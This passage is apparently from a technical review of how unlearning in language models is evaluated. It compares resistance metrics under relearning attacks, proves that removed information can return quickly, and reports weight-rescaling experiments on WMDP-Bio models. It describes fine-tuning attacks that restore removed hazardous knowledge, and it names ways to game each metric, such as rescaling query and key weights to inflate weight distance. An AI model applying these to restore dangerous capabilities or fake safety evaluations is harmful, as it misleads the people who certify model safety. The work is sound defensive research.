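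The FRAG figure is hard to reproduce. The published scores for the individual checkpoints without FRP give −0.10 for distance, as reported, but only about −0.30 for FRAG, and rounding can't explain the difference. Much of the remaining correlation comes from the difference between a pruning method and the rest. Among the 18 checkpoints unlearned with GradDiff, NPO and RMU, the correlation is close to zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks such methods only coarsely, because these methods change nearly all the weights a little and all score close to zero. The correlation also depends heavily on FRAG's formula, and on the smaller model it changed from −0.92 to +0.57 when Chen and colleagues replaced the importance scores with Fisher information.

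Comparing edits of nearly equal size gives better evidence that placement matters. At distances of 86 and 89, relearning raised extraction strength by 0.173 for the older pruning method and 0.079 for FRP. At distances of about 120, it raised extraction strength by 0.144 and 0.049, respectively. FRP had lower utility in both pairs, so placement may not explain the whole difference.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* finds the opposite relationship for another structural measure, CoFi. Across 11 checkpoints, models whose internal structure had changed more for the forgotten content recovered more of it, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This is partly because models with almost no structural change had forgotten almost nothing and so had nothing to regain. A second CoFi score, which reflects general damage, helps distinguish a model that resists relearning from one that has collapsed.

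### How long relearning takes

Relearning convergence delay measures recovery over the whole course of an attack instead of at its end. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* defines it as the area between the model's forget-set loss during relearning and the loss of a fully relearned model. In practice, the tester adds up the difference over a limited number of steps:

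delay ≈ sum over steps 0 to K of (current loss − fully relearned loss)

Suppose model A starts with an excess loss of 4 that halves at every step, while model B starts at 1 and loses a tenth at every step. A forget metric based on loss would rank A higher. Over a long attack, the delay, which is the sum of the excess losses, is 8 for A and 10 for B, so B is harder to relearn. But the sum of only the first five values is 7.75 for A and about 4.1 for B, which reverses the ranking. The paper proves that the error from stopping the sum early shrinks exponentially, but for a model that relearns slowly, the error can still take many steps to become small.

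The measure also depends on the attacker's optimizer. The paper's own method combines gradient ascent with weight decay and random noise to make the loss surface harder to descend. On image classifiers, it greatly delayed relearning by gradient descent, with little loss of utility. When the attack on an image generator used the Adam optimizer, adding gradient ascent and noise to two existing methods shortened the delay, from 538 to 517 and from 530 to 507. A selection rule based on one optimizer could therefore favor models that relearn faster with another.

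### Why removing information is no guarantee

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information from a model does not guarantee that an attacker will be slow to recover it. A measure of what remains in the model therefore does not necessarily avoid these problems.

Their simplest example is a model with one weight, a, that outputs a·x and must learn to output its input x, which is either −1 or 1. With a = 0 it always outputs zero, so its output contains no information about the right answer. If the model never trained on any of the attacker's data, the weight contains no information about that data either. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 brings a to 1, where the model is always right.

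A second example is a model with weights a and b that outputs a·b·x. The settings (a = 0, b = 1) and (a = 0, b = 0) both always output zero, so they forget equally well, and a practitioner could not use any score computed from the outputs to choose between them. Gradient descent restores perfect performance in one step from the first setting, but it never moves from the second because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight, which is zero.

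Rosati and colleagues also show that the same function can be fast or slow to relearn depending on how the weights represent it. A transformer's attention layers multiply query vectors by key vectors. Scaling the query weights by α and the key weights by 1/α leaves every product unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before, but gradient descent takes different steps. In one run with a small BERT model that had undergone unlearning, this rescaling cut recovery from 280 steps to 25.

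They applied the same change to the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, which they trained on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates. The table gives the median number of updates and the mean accuracy over three runs.

| Model | α | Updates to 60% training accuracy | Final training accuracy | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
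| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling made the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one, although the unfiltered model had lost no knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker can rescale the weights. That goes somewhat beyond the results, because the rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower than the unscaled unfiltered one on held-out questions, and the experiment used one optimizer and a short attack. The six-point gap is also uncertain, since each setting had three runs and the spreads were two to five points.

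Rosati and colleagues stress that unlearning and filtering remain useful despite the proof. Either can still slow an attack. But the proof means that a developer who wants to guarantee resistance has to show both what the model no longer contains and how little progress an attacker can make per step.

### Costs and loopholes

Practitioners who select models by a measure will tend to find ones that score well for the wrong reasons. The table lists what each measure requires and an easy way for a shallow or useless edit to pass it. The times are for Chen and colleagues' hardware, which for FRAG was a single A6000 graphics card.

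| Measure | Cost per checkpoint | How a poor edit could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Score after relearning | About 30 minutes at 1 billion parameters, over an hour at 14 billion | The model has collapsed, or resists only the attack used for selection |
| Forget score at equal utility | Several evaluations to find α, but no training | The edit hides the content from the metric |
| Weight distance | One pass over both sets of weights | The developer adds noise or rescales the weights |
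| FRAG | 25 seconds at 1 billion parameters, about 4 minutes at 14 billion | The edit is well placed but far too small |
| Relearning convergence delay | A relearning run, plus a fully relearned model for comparison | The edit raises the starting loss, or slows only the tester's optimizer |

Weight distance is the easiest measure to exploit. A developer could unlearn just enough to pass a forget threshold, then scale the query weights up and the key weights down by the same factor. This would make the distance as large as the developer liked without changing forgetting or utility.

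FRAG has the opposite weakness because it uses cosine similarity, which ignores the size of an edit. A change a thousandth as large with the same pattern gets the same score. In the pruning sweep, FRAG rose only from 1.5 to 2.4 percent between the lightest and heaviest edits, although extraction strength after relearning fell by more than two thirds. A practitioner would have to pair FRAG with a forget threshold, and even then it would barely distinguish the heavier edits.

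Selecting by recovery is harder to exploit if the developer checks utility first and keeps some attacks out of the search. The final test could then use a different optimizer, a wider range of learning rates, new data and several rescalings of the weights. Rosati and colleagues argue that any claim of resistance has to hold for the fastest-training version of the model that an attacker can reach with little effort.

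Such a search would take substantial time but is feasible for small models. With 27 trials per method, as in *OpenUnlearning*, and ten checkpoints per trial, relearning every checkpoint of a one-billion-parameter model once would take about 135 hours, while FRAG would take less than two. But because FRAG hardly distinguishes one dense edit from another, it would save little work in choosing among checkpoints from gradient ascent or NPO.
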